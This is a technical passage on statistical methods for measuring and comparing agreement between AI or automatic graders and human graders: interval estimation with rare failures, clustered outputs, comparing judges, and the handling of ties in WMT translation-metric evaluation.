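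Suppose two graders agree on all 100 outputs and fail four of them. Adding 1 to each cell and then using the Fisher interval gives 0.40 to 0.96, and adding 0.5 gives 0.40 to 0.99. If they fail fifteen instead, the intervals are 0.74 to 0.98 and 0.76 to 0.99. All four intervals exclude 1, so they would be wrong if the graders really did always agree.

Lui and Cumberland found that adding 0.5 to every cell whenever one was empty substantially improved the plain interval for gamma. The evidence for other measures is mixed. *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio of the weighted* (2024) tested the same addition in comparisons of two diagnostic tests, using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement. With samples of 25 to 50, it recommends the addition for the ratio of two kappas. For their difference, the addition improved coverage, but intervals that failed without it still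 failed.

Pseudo-counts cause more trouble on longer scales. Two five-point scales form 25 cells, so adding one to each cell adds 25 invented outputs with no association between the graders. If 100 real outputs have a rho of 0.8 and both graders use all grades equally often, adding these lowers rho to 0.64. Smaller additions, such as 1/25 per cell, would distort rho less, but the size chosen would need to be tested in separate simulations.

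*Bayesian* intervals use pseudo-counts differently. The evaluator starts with a prior distribution over possible population tables and updates it with the observed counts. Sachs, Gabriel and Fay (2024) note in *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* that with a uniform prior, the updated distribution is a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the observed counts plus one. The evaluator draws several thousand tables from it, calculates tau-b or rho for each, and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval.

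When two graders agree on all 100 outputs, the lower limit for phi is roughly 0.5 if both fail the same four outputs and 0.8 if both fail the same fifteen. If both pass all 100, the method still gives an interval, from roughly 0 to 0.9, but the prior determines nearly all of it because the sample contains almost no information about whether the graders would fail the same outputs.

A uniform prior also assumes that each grader fails half of all outputs on average, which poorly describes a test with a 96% pass rate. An evaluator could use earlier results to choose a better prior. With either prior, a 95% Bayesian interval has 95% coverage on average over populations drawn from that prior, but its coverage for a particular population can be higher or lower.

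### Exact test inversion

Sachs and colleagues offer a method with guaranteed coverage. To find the lower limit, it tests candidate values. For each candidate, it finds the largest probability of a result at least as high as the observed one in any population whose coefficient is no higher than the candidate. If this probability is below 2.5%, the method rejects the candidate. The same procedure in the other direction gives the upper limit.

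They prove that the resulting interval has at least its nominal coverage for any continuous function of the table's probabilities. In practice, their software approximates the largest probability by random search. Their simulations tested a measure of similarity between distributions and the largest of several proportions, but not a rank correlation. In one condition for the similarity measure, with two samples of ten observations, the bootstrap had 44% coverage and the exact method had 96.5%.

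One difficulty in applying the method to phi is that phi is not continuous where one grader passes everything, so the user has to decide how to rank samples with an undefined coefficient. If these samples rank highest, the lower limit after perfect agreement is −1, because even a population with a phi of −1 produces undefined samples nearly every time if one grader passes almost every output and the other fails almost every output.

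Second, the lower limit can be very low even if undefined samples count as the lowest results. Samples are naturally ordered by their estimated coefficient, which is 1 for every sample with perfect agreement. With 100 outputs, the lower limit is therefore about 0.12 whether the graders share one failure or fifty. A population with a phi of 0.12 can produce perfect agreement 2.5% of the time, usually with a single shared failure. Ordering samples by a statistic that also increases with the number of shared failures would give a more useful interval.

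The computation is manageable for pass/fail grades, since 100 outputs can produce only 176,851 different tables. With two five-point scales, even 20 outputs can produce more than a trillion. *Powerful Exact Unconditional Tests for Agreement between Two Raters with Binary Endpoints* develops related tests for Cohen's kappa, which equals phi when the two raters have the same pass rate.

The next table compares the lower limits for phi after perfect agreement on 100 outputs. It also lists the measures on which the simulations above tested each method. These did not include tau-b or rho.

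| Method | 4 shared failures | 15 shared failures | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile likelihood | 0.76 | 0.93 | Gamma |
| Score | 0.66 | 0.86 | Gamma |
| Rule of three, two-sided | 0.53 | 0.86 | Single proportions |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | about 0.5 | about 0.8 | None of these measures |
| Half a count per cell, Fisher | 0.40 | 0.76 | Gamma and weighted kappa, with other intervals |
| One count per cell, Fisher | 0.40 | 0.74 | F1, with the bootstrap |
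| Exact inversion, ordered by phi | 0.12 | 0.12 | Other functions of a table |

The methods other than exact inversion give lower limits from 0.40 to 0.76 with four shared failures and from 0.74 to 0.93 with fifteen. An evaluator with only four should report the counts themselves, and choosing a different method can't make up for having too few failures.

### Grading more of the likely failures

The model can often grade thousands of outputs cheaply, while human grades are expensive. The evaluator can ask the human to grade a larger share of the outputs the model failed than of those it passed. Suppose the model fails 4% of a large pool, and the human grades 50 of its failures and 50 of its passes. In the population used throughout this section, this sample will contain about 31 shared failures, compared with two or three in a random sample of 100.

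This changes the estimand, because the model fails half of the outputs in the new sample but only 4% of those in the pool. Phi calculated directly from the 100 pairs estimates 0.65 instead of 0.61. To recover the original estimand, the evaluator weights each output by its group's share of the pool divided by that group's share of the sample, which is 0.96/0.5 = 1.92 for outputs the model passed and 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 for those it failed. The evaluator then calculates phi from the weighted proportions. A bootstrap must resample each group separately.

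Weighting reduces the standard error from 0.21 for a random sample to 0.15. The best split, about 26 outputs that the model failed and 74 that it passed, gives 0.13. It includes more passes because the failures that the model missed are among them, and these are rare and have a large effect on phi. If the human graded only outputs that the model failed, the sample would contain no missed failures.

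Rare grades therefore remain a problem among the outputs the model passed. In about 45% of samples, the human finds no failures among the 50 passes. If the human also confirms 31 of the model's 50 failures, the weighted phi is 0.78. But by the rule of three, the human could fail up to 6% of the model's passes, which would lower phi to 0.40. An ordinary standard error would not reflect this possibility.

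A safer method starts with separate exact intervals for two rates, how often the human fails outputs that the model failed and how often the human fails outputs that the model passed. The evaluator then calculates the lowest and highest phi that the two intervals allow. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) uses a similar approach for precision and shows that the confidence levels multiply. Two 95% intervals together guarantee only about 90% confidence, so a 95% interval for phi requires two 97.5% intervals.

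If the model gives scores as well as passes and fails, the human can also grade more of the lowest-scoring passes, where missed failures are probably more common. The evaluator can weight those outputs in the same way.

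## Several outputs per prompt and several graders

All the intervals so far treat the outputs as independent draws. But evaluators often sample several answers to each prompt, or run several AI systems on the same prompts, and outputs that share a prompt tend to get similar grades. Suppose the hundred outputs in the running example are five answers to each of 20 prompts, and each grader gives all five answers to a prompt the same grade. The human and the model then both pass 16 prompts, both fail two and disagree on two. The sample contains only 20 independent observations, but its table of grades is the same as it would be for a hundred unrelated outputs.

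No tie correction can fix this, because tie corrections use only that table. Tau-b is still 0.608, and its standard error formula still gives 0.113. Avoiding ties would not help either, since continuous scores can be just as similar within a prompt.

Tests of independence also give too many false alarms. If two unrelated graders each fail the answers to three of 20 prompts, they share at least one failed prompt 40% of the time. With five identically graded answers per prompt, one shared prompt is enough to give a phi of 0.22 and a z of 2.1, so a nominal 5% test gives a false alarm 40% of the time. A permutation test that shuffles single outputs has the same problem. If every prompt has the same number of answers, the analyst can shuffle whole prompts instead. *Rank correlation inferences for clustered data with small sample size* (Hunsberger, Long and colleagues, 2022) develops clustered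 tests for Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, including versions that allow ties.

### The clustered variance

The standard error of tau-b came from each output's contribution to the coefficient: 0.07 for a shared pass, −2.78 for a disagreement and 2.22 for a shared failure. With independent outputs, we square the contributions and add them up. When outputs share prompts, we first add the contributions within each prompt, and then square and add these sums:

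standard error = (1/n) × √[Σ over prompts (sum of the prompt's contributions)²]

n is still the number of outputs. In the example with identical answers, the sum is 0.35 for each of the 16 prompts whose outputs both graders pass, −13.9 for each of the two where they disagree, and 11.1 for each of the two where both fail the outputs. The squares of these sums add up to 634, so the standard error is √634 / 100 = 0.25, more than twice the original 0.113.

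The square of a prompt's sum includes the products of contributions from different answers to that prompt. If those contributions are unrelated, the products average zero and the standard error stays at about 0.113. If they are identical, the variance is five times as large. The same calculation works for rho, using rho's own contributions. Miller uses the corresponding formula for average scores. On a maths test that asks each of 250 questions in ten languages, it gave a standard error 1.88 times the usual one. On a reading test with about three questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10.

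Most evaluations lie between these extremes. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how similar two outputs from the same prompt are, here in their contributions to the coefficient. With equal numbers of answers per prompt, clustering multiplies the variance by the *design effect*, which Anglin gives as 1 + ICC × (answers per prompt − 1). For the running example with five answers per prompt:

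| ICC | Design effect | Standard error of tau-b | Equivalent number of independent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.113 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.133 | 71 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.167 | 45 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.252 | 20 |

For a fixed number of human grades, grading more prompts is therefore better than grading more answers per prompt. Anglin calculates the 95% interval for a proportion of 0.90 estimated from 400 texts with an ICC of 0.1. It extends 0.043 in each direction if each author wrote ten of the texts, and 0.093 if each wrote 50.

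With few prompts, the multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because the estimated variance is uncertain. A common remedy is to take the multiplier from Student's t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are prompts, which gives 2.09 for 20 prompts. The Fisher interval for the 20 prompts with identical answers then runs from −0.13 to 0.91, compared with 0.34 to 0.78 for a hundred independent outputs. The wider interval is still only approximate, because each grader fails only three prompts.

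*Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (Tu, Li and Shepherd, 2024) tested clustered intervals for midrank rho. Coverage was good on five- and ten-point scales with 100 clusters of 20 observations. In simulations with continuous data, intervals for the ordinary rho across all observations needed at least ten clusters for good coverage. The rating scales in the paper used all grades equally often, so ten prompts may be far too few when most outputs pass.

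Tu and colleagues also separate the ordinary coefficient into two parts, which measure how similarly the graders rank the clusters and how similarly they rank observations within a cluster. If both graders' ranks have an ICC of 0.75, overall rho is approximately three quarters of the first coefficient plus one quarter of the second. A model's grades could thus have a rho of 0.65 because they closely match the other grader's ranking of prompts (0.8), even though they barely separate good from bad answers to the same prompt (0.2). Clustered standard errors don't change how the two parts combine, but the weights do when prompts have different numbers of answers, so the evaluator must choose between weighting prompts equally and weighting answers equally.

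### The cluster bootstrap

A *cluster bootstrap* draws prompts with replacement and includes all of a prompt's outputs each time it draws that prompt. Otherwise it works like the ordinary bootstrap. *PersistBench* (2026) resamples prompts this way.

Resampling whole clusters can make intervals noticeably wider even when the clusters are small. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared language models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals, six from each of 200 literature contexts. Resampling contexts instead of pairs made the intervals for the models' ability scores 11% to 27% wider.

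The method is weak when there are few prompts. In the example with 20 prompts, 12% of resamples contain neither of the two prompts that both graders fail. In about 7% of resamples, at least one grader passes everything, so tau-b is undefined. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had a similar problem with a regression on rare harmful answers. It had 84 answers for each of 20 items, but the calculation failed in 26 of 1,000 resamples, which the paper dropped. It relied on an ordinary large-sample p-value instead, although 20 items are also few for that method.

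Coverage can be too low even when every resample gives a result. Anglin simulated a classifier with 90% accuracy and an ICC of about 0.1, using 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts. Intervals that ignored the clustering had about 65% coverage. With 20 people, the cluster bootstrap had 91.7% coverage after a small pseudo-count was added. A *hierarchical* bootstrap, which also resamples each person's texts, had 94.7% coverage.

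The hierarchical version gives wider intervals because it counts part of the variation twice. Resampling people already reproduces the random differences among their texts, and resampling the texts adds more. In Anglin's simulation, the extra width compensated for having too few people, but it made the intervals too conservative when there were only about three texts per person. Anglin recommends the cluster bootstrap for that case. These results are for proportions, so they show what can go wrong but don't give a coverage rate for tau-b.

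Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered normal intervals for accuracy had poor coverage in small samples. A Bayesian model that gave each group of questions its own accuracy did much better. But the main simulations favoured this model because they drew the true accuracies from the distributions it assumed.

### New prompts, new systems, or both

When several AI systems answer the same prompts, each output shares its prompt with some outputs and its system with others. The right interval depends on whether the evaluator expects the prompts, the systems, or both to change in future use.

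| What the interval should cover | What to resample | What stays together |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same systems | Prompts | All systems' outputs for each prompt |
| New systems, same prompts | Systems | All of each system's outputs |
| New prompts and new systems | Both, separately | The outputs where the drawn systems and prompts meet |

For the first two targets, the clustered formula works with prompts or systems as the clusters. For the third, the evaluator adds the two clustered variances and subtracts the ordinary variance, which both of them include. If the standard error is 0.15 when clustering by prompt, 0.18 when clustering by system and 0.113 without clustering, the combined standard error is √(0.15² + 0.18² − 0.113²) = 0.21. This method needs a reasonable number of both prompts and systems, and many evaluations include only a handful of systems.

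The same question applies to topics. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the 14 subjects of an exam with 12,032 questions as clusters. With about 860 questions per subject, even an ICC of 0.01 would multiply the variance by almost ten. Correcting for this is appropriate if the subjects represent a wider range of subjects. If the claim concerns only these 14, the evaluator should keep them fixed and resample questions within each.

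The three resampling schemes come from *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021). Earlier researchers had rarely reported confidence intervals for the correlation between an automatic summarization metric and human judgements, and the few intervals that Deutsch, Dror and Roth found came from resampling only the systems. They used three sets of human annotations, each covering between 16 and 58 systems and either 48 or 100 input texts.

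To compare the schemes, Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and the inputs at random into two halves. They computed a 95% interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half, repeating this 1,000 times. The table shows how often the interval contained that correlation, using the Pearson correlation between systems' average scores. "Fabbri" and "Bhandari" are two sets of annotations of news article summaries.

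| Resampled | TAC 2008 | Fabbri | Bhandari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Deutsch and colleagues took 95% coverage as the ideal and concluded that resampling both systems and inputs was best. But the correlation in the second half has its own sampling error. If the two halves vary equally, an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time contains the other half's value only about 83% of the time, because 1.96/√2 is 1.39. Judged against 83%, resampling only inputs still gives intervals that are far too narrow for new systems. Resampling both looks about right on the first dataset and too wide on the other two, while resampling only systems comes close on all three.

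Resampling both systems and prompts can give intervals that are too wide because some of the variation comes from the individual output rather than from the system or the prompt. Resampling systems reproduces this variation once, resampling prompts reproduces it again, and combining the two adds it a third time. If outputs were unrelated, the intervals could be up to 1.7 times as wide as necessary. The excess is small when differences between systems or prompts account for most of the variation.

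Even so, much uncertainty remained. For ROUGE-2, a metric that counts two-word sequences shared with a reference summary, the interval for Kendall's coefficient between the systems' average metric scores and average human scores was 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC 2008, which had 58 systems. On the Fabbri annotations, which had 16 systems, the interval was −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric might order anywhere from about a tenth to over half of the pairs of systems differently from the human graders.

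More recent evaluations often resample along one dimension and acknowledge this. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) resamples 53 "runners" and then the cases within each, and notes that this does not fully resample both runners and cases. The runners share the same cases, so the scheme misses the uncertainty added by cases that are hard for every runner. *Beyond Detection* (2026) resamples 20 families of test scenarios and warns that its intervals describe variation across those constructed families and give no guarantee about deployment.

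### When human graders disagree

If one human grades everything, an interval for tau-b or rho describes how well the model would match that person on new outputs. It does not account for differences between that person and other graders, no matter how many outputs the person grades.

Pooling grades from humans who differ only in leniency can lower the coefficient. In the earlier example of normally distributed impressions with a correlation of 0.8, a model that passes 85% of outputs has a phi of 0.43 with a human who passes 95% and 0.53 with one who passes 75%. If each human grades a random half of the outputs and the evaluator pools the grades, the human pass rate is 85% and phi is about 0.45. With a single human who passes 85%, phi would be 0.54. The evaluator should therefore check the coefficient for each grader separately.

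To describe a population of graders, the evaluator needs several of them, ideally all grading the same outputs. Suppose the model's coefficients with three humans are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The choice of graders gives their average a standard error of 0.1/√3 = 0.058, and the t multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 with only two degrees of freedom. The interval is then 0.35 to 0.85, even if there are so many prompts that sampling them adds almost no uncertainty. A bootstrap over graders and prompts is unreliable with only three graders, because one in nine resamples draws the same human three times.

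Combining several humans' grades by majority vote or averaging changes the estimand to the association with a panel of that size. This association is often higher than the association with a single grader because some individual errors cancel out. An interval for a panel of three therefore does not apply to a later evaluation that uses one human.

The summarization study gives only indirect evidence on this point. It reached different conclusions about which metrics were best on the Fabbri and Bhandari annotations. But the two sets used different grading methods and covered different selections of summaries, one drawn at random and the other chosen to include a range of quality. Differences between graders may also have contributed, but their effect cannot be isolated with these data.

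### Comparing two judges

Evaluators often want to know which of two model graders follows the human more closely. Suppose a second judge grades the same hundred outputs as the model in the running example:

| Human | First judge | Second judge | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 77 |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | 3 |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | 5 |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | 5 |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | 3 |
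| Fail | Fail | Fail | 7 |

Tau-b is 0.61 for the first judge and 0.37 for the second. Their separate Fisher intervals, 0.34 to 0.78 and 0.10 to 0.59, overlap considerably. This overlap does not mean the difference could easily be due to chance, because both coefficients depend on the same outputs and human grades. If a sample contains many outputs that are hard to grade, both coefficients tend to fall.

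The standard error of the difference takes this into account:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × correlation × SE₁ × SE₂)

This correlation is between the two coefficients across repeated samples. Pohle and colleagues prove that several rank correlations from the same data are jointly normal in large samples, with covariances that one can calculate. In practice, it is simpler to subtract each output's contribution to the second coefficient from its contribution to the first and treat the differences like ordinary contributions. In the example, the coefficients have standard errors of 0.113 and 0.126 and a correlation of 0.70. The standard error of their difference is 0.093, so the 95% interval for the difference of 0.24 is 0.05 to 0.42. Treating the coefficients as independent would give a standard error of 0.169 and an interval from −0.10 to 0.57.

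With several outputs per prompt, the differences in contributions must also be summed within each prompt before squaring. A bootstrap also works if it computes both coefficients, and their difference, from each draw of prompts. *Beyond Detection* reuses its draws across models in this way. Bootstrapping the two judges separately would ignore the correlation between their coefficients.

Pairing helps only if the coefficients are positively correlated. Newson compares two predictors of an allergy marker in 4,848 children, using Somers' D on the Fisher scale. The standard error of the difference is almost exactly what it would be if the coefficients were independent. Pairing would similarly help little in comparing two judges that make unrelated errors.

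Deutsch and colleagues prefer a permutation test for such comparisons. The test randomly chooses, for each summary, whether to swap the two metrics' scores, then recomputes the difference between their correlations. When they compared a metric with a deliberately weakened version of itself, the permutation test detected the difference more often than the bootstrap that resampled both systems and inputs. Williams' test, which assumes normal data, almost never detected it.

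Because metrics use different scales, the permutation test standardises each one's scores before swapping them. With coarse grades, this can remove many of the original ties. If one pass/fail judge passes 85% of outputs and the other 95%, a pass becomes 0.42 for the first and 0.23 for the second, so after the swaps each set of scores can contain four different values instead of two. For two pass/fail judges, the test should swap the original grades. Even then, it assumes that the two judges' grades are interchangeable. Two judges with the same tau-b but different pass rates do not meet that condition, so an interval for the difference between their coefficients is safer.

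## Practice in evaluating AI graders

Machine translation researchers have long compared automatic graders with human ones, and they encountered ties early. At the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), teams submit programs called *metrics* that score translations, and the organisers measure how well the scores match human ratings. In 2022, 13 to 15 systems translated each source segment, and comparisons were usually between translations of the same segment. People who evaluate AI systems make similar comparisons when several systems answer the same prompts.

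Deutsch and colleagues, in *Ties Matter*, counted how often two translations of the same segment received the same score in the 2022 data:

| Source of the scores | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 53% | 42% | 44% |
| Metric-X (regression) | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| COMET-22 (regression) | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| GEMBA with GPT-3.5 | 60% | 57% | 51% |
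| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 70% | 47% | 60% |

Metric-X and COMET-22 output decimals, so their scores almost never tie. GEMBA prompts a language model for a score, and the model returns only a small set of values. Any comparison of the two kinds of metric therefore depends heavily on how the coefficient handles ties.

### Four formulas under one name

Between 2010 and 2022, WMT used four different formulas and called all of them Kendall's tau. In the table, C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, H is the number of pairs the human does not tie, and T is the number that only the metric ties. The last column gives the value of each formula for the running example, where a human and a model each pass 85 of 100 outputs.

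| Years | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | (C − D − T) / H | 0.25 |
| 2013 | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.94 |
| 2014–2016 | (C − D) / H | 0.61 |
| 2021–2022 | tau-b | 0.61 |

The 2013 formula is gamma, and the 2014 formula is Somers' D with the human's grade as the outcome. The 2010 formula counts every tie from the metric as a discordant pair, so ties can only lower the metric's coefficient. Breaking the ties at random turns about half of them into concordant pairs, which in the running example would raise the coefficient from 0.25 to about 0.61 without adding any information. Deutsch and colleagues found the same effect in real data, where random tie-breaking raised the coefficient for GEMBA with GPT-3.5 from −0.34 to about 0.15.

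Their list of variants also includes tau-c, which WMT never used. The formula they print for tau-c omits Stuart's factor of 2, so its values cannot exceed one half.

The choice of formula changed which metrics ranked highest. On the English–German data, GEMBA with GPT-4 ranked first of 18 under tau-b and fifteenth under the 2010 formula. A paper that reports "Kendall's tau" for a language-model grader without naming the version omits a choice that can matter more than sampling error.

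### Six translations and two metrics

None of the four formulas gives a metric credit for tying two translations that the human also tied. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the consequence with six translations:

| Translation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Coarse metric | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine metric | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

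The coarse metric ties the same four translations as the human and makes one mistake, swapping the last two. The fine metric correctly orders every pair that the human separates, but it also ranks the four translations that the human tied. Tau-b is 0.78 for the coarse metric and 0.77 for the fine one. The other three WMT formulas give the fine metric a 1, the same score they would give a metric that copied the human's scores.

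Which metric is better depends on whether the four outputs graded zero differ in quality. If they do, the fine metric may have detected the differences. But WMT's experts mark individual errors, and a zero means they found none, so Deutsch and colleagues treat most of these ties as genuine ties in quality.

### Averages that leave out groups

WMT usually computed a coefficient for each source segment and averaged the results. Tau-b is undefined for a segment if the human or the metric gives every translation the same score. The averages left such segments out, so each metric was averaged over a different set. For English–German, the average covered 773 segments for MaTESe, a metric with many ties, and 1,133 for Metric-X. MaTESe had the higher average, 0.281 against 0.270, but Metric-X averaged 0.296 on the same 773 segments.

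If segments with an undefined tau-b are left out of the average, a team could raise its average by making its scores coarser. Deutsch and colleagues sorted Metric-X's decimal scores into a few equal-width buckets. In segments where the translations were hard to tell apart, all the scores fell into one bucket, so tau-b was undefined and the segment was excluded. The average over the remaining segments rose substantially.

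The same thing happens to anyone who averages tau-b over prompts, and pass/fail grades make it much worse. Suppose outputs like those in the running example come in groups of five answers per prompt, and the prompt has no effect on the grades. At least one of the two graders then gives all five answers the same grade for 56% of prompts. The results for a large number of prompts are:

| Treatment of prompts without a coefficient | Average |
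|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.77 |
| Count them as zero | 0.34 |
| Add up the pairs from all prompts, then compute one tau-b | 0.61 |

Only the last figure agrees with the coefficient for the whole population. Leaving prompts out gives too high a figure because small groups with both grades present most often contain a single failure that both graders caught. Counting them as zero penalises the model for prompts on which all five answers were good and both graders marked them as good.

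An interval around 0.77 can have correct coverage for the average over the remaining prompts. But that average includes only prompts where the model grader used both grades, so the quantity being estimated changes from one model grader to the next. Pooling the pairs avoids this, and the interval can then be computed from the clustered standard error or a bootstrap over prompts. An evaluator who prefers an average over prompts should at least report how many prompts it covers.

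### Pairwise accuracy

Deutsch and colleagues proposed replacing tau with *pairwise accuracy*, the share of all pairs that the metric orders as the human does or ties when the human ties them. It is always defined, and it clearly separates the two metrics in the six-translation example, with 0.93 for the coarse metric and 0.60 for the fine one.

In the running example, the model correctly orders 800 pairs and correctly ties 3,225, so its pairwise accuracy is 4,025 / 4,950 = 0.81. A judge that passes every output regardless of quality orders no pairs, but it correctly ties the 3,675 pairs that the human ties, so its accuracy is still 0.74.

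For pass/fail grades there is a simple reason why the two are so close. The model treats a pair as the human does exactly when it makes the same error, or no error, on both outputs. If the graders agree on a share A of outputs, and the two kinds of disagreement have shares b and c, then in the population

pairwise accuracy = A² + b² + c²

which is 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.815 here. Pairwise accuracy is thus close to the square of the plain agreement rate, and it has the same weakness: when nearly everything passes, agreement is easy. The next table holds tau-b at 0.61 and changes only the pass rate, which is the same for both graders.

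| Pass rate | Tie rate | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of a judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 0.745 | 0.815 | 0.745 |
| 96% | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The last column always equals the human's tie rate. A pairwise accuracy means little without that rate, and accuracies from test sets with different tie rates are not comparable.

A confidence interval for the share of correctly judged pairs is easier to build than one for tau-b because the denominator is fixed. The calculation starts with the share of other outputs with which each output forms a correctly judged pair. In the running example, that share is 0.90 for an output on which the graders agree and 0.05 for one on which they disagree. These shares have a standard deviation of 0.255. The standard error is twice the standard deviation divided by √n, or 0.051, which gives a 95% interval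 of 0.71 to 0.91.

That interval contains 0.74, but the useful comparison is the difference between the model and the judge that passes everything. Subtracting the judge's share from the model's for each output gives a mean difference of 0.07. The standard deviation of these differences gives a standard error of 0.059, so the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.19. A hundred outputs are therefore too few to establish that the model has higher pairwise accuracy than this baseline, even though tau-b shows overwhelming evidence of an association in the same data. The two results are compatible because grades can be associated without the improvement over the baseline being large enough to detect. An evaluator who switches to pairwise accuracy on skewed pass/fail grades should expect to need more data to distinguish graders from this baseline.

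If the pairs are formed within prompts, each prompt's accuracy is one observation and the clustered methods apply. A bootstrap that resamples systems should skip pairs made up of two copies of the same system, because the copies tie in both sets of grades and count as a correct pair. With 15 systems, about 7% of pairs are of this kind, enough to raise an accuracy of 0.60 to about 0.63.

### Tie calibration

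Pairwise accuracy unfairly penalizes metrics that output decimals, since they can never match a human tie. *Tie calibration* addresses this by treating two translations as tied if their scores differ by no more than a threshold. It tries every difference that occurs in the data as the threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. For Metric-X on English–German, the best threshold was 0.04; for GEMBA with GPT-4, whose scale runs to 100, it was 4.

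Metric-X then ranked first with an accuracy of 0.605, MaTESe fourth with 0.582, and GEMBA (using GPT-4) sixth with 0.573. A constant metric, included as a baseline, scored 0.534, which is the human tie rate. All 17 real metrics scored between this baseline and 0.605, so the human tie rate accounted for most of every score.

A calibrated threshold does not always carry over to new data. For Chinese–English, the human tie rate was 23% in 2021 and 41% in 2022, and the best threshold for one year worked poorly for the other. The program also picks the threshold using the same human scores that it then uses for the evaluation, which slightly inflates the result. This hardly matters with thousands of pairs, but it may with a hundred outputs. A bootstrap should repeat the threshold search in every resample so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the threshold.

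With coarse grades, calibration can also hide a grader's skill. The second judge from the comparison of two judges, which had a tau-b of 0.37, has a pairwise accuracy of 0.72. Tying every pair would give 0.74, so the search would choose a threshold that does this. The leaderboard would then show the same 0.74 for this judge, which has some skill, as for a judge that passes everything.

### What WMT uses now

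WMT adopted tie-calibrated accuracy in 2023 and kept it through 2025. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), the latter one of the measure's inventors, object that pairwise accuracy ignores the size of differences, so a trivial preference between two near-perfect translations counts as much as the difference between a good translation and a useless one. Their strongest evidence is a "sentinel" metric that scores the translation without using the source text, yet ranked 6th of 26 under calibrated accuracy on the 2024 English–German data. It probably detects clumsy wording, which is frequent but which human raters penalise lightly.

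Their replacement, *Pairwise Difference Pearson* (PDP), takes the score difference between every two translations of the same segment, pools the differences from all segments, and computes one Pearson correlation between the human and metric differences. Under PDP, the sentinel drops to 16th. However, a single extreme score can change the result.

Dilanni and Deutsch prove that the Pearson correlation of all pairwise differences equals the Pearson correlation of the raw scores. For pass/fail grades, PDP over all pairs is therefore phi, which is 0.61 in the running example, the same as tau-b. When PDP is restricted to pairs within prompts, it is the pooled coefficient that avoids the problem of undefined groups. A pass/fail scale also has no outliers. Researchers who compare pass/fail graders can thus use PDP with every interval method that works for phi, provided they treat prompts as clusters.

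The 2025 results suggest another problem with calibrated accuracy. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) scored 48 graders, including 12 general-purpose language models. The language models did badly on individual segments. GPT-4.1, the best of them, averaged 0.489 over the 14 language pairs with reference translations, while chrF, which just counts matching character sequences, averaged 0.554. Yet GPT-4.1 was in the top group at ranking whole translation systems. Lavie and colleagues call the segment-level result surprising and mention harder source texts, longer segments and smaller samples as possible causes.

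Ties probably explain much of this result. One baseline reads only the source text, so it gives all translations of a segment the same score, and its accuracy of 0.193 must equal the human tie rate. The human raters judged whole paragraphs, using a 0–100 slider for most languages, and tied only about 19% of pairs. A grader that never tied and ordered translations at random would get half of the other 81% right, for an accuracy of 0.40. Eleven of the 12 language models scored lower than that, including Claude 4 at 0.352, which was in the second-best group at ranking systems. They probably tied many pairs that the human raters separated, rather than ordering translations worse than chance, and calibration cannot remove those ties, though it can add others.

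If the human also ties a share p of the pairs that a grader ties, the grader's accuracy on those pairs is p when its ties are left alone and (1 − p)/2 when they are broken at random. Random tie-breaking therefore gives higher accuracy whenever p is below one third. Deutsch and colleagues argued that pairwise accuracy has no systematic bias for or against ties. That was reasonable for data in which humans tied half of all pairs, but when humans tie only 19% of pairs, the measure favours a grader that adds noise to its scores.

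WMT26 (2026) asked participants to predict human scores from 0 to 100, and *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report from Tencent, gives PDP as the new official segment-level measure. Language models now lead, with 0.736 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 0.735 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.601 for chrF. The models, languages and annotation method also changed, so their lead can't be attributed to the new measure alone.

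A new WMT26 task asks for a pass/fail grade on whether a translation is free of errors. WMT26 ranks entries by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is phi, citing the likely imbalance between the two classes. Phi handles imbalance better than accuracy does, in that a grader can't score well by giving everything the same label. (One of the official baselines does this, and its phi is undefined, 0/0.) But phi still can't reach 1 when the grader's pass rate differs from that of the reference labels.

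*Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes the design of a competition entry for grading translations. The organisers count a translation as error-free if it has no marked errors and a human score of at least 85, but they used a new annotation method, so nobody could know in advance what share would pass. Garland and Berger plotted phi against the pass mark for two example graders with similar ROC curves and found that one had a slightly higher peak and the other a broader one. They preferred a broad peak because phi falls less if the pass mark is wrong. If the organisers convert an entrant's numerical scores to pass/fail labels, its rank will partly reflect how well it guessed the human pass rate.

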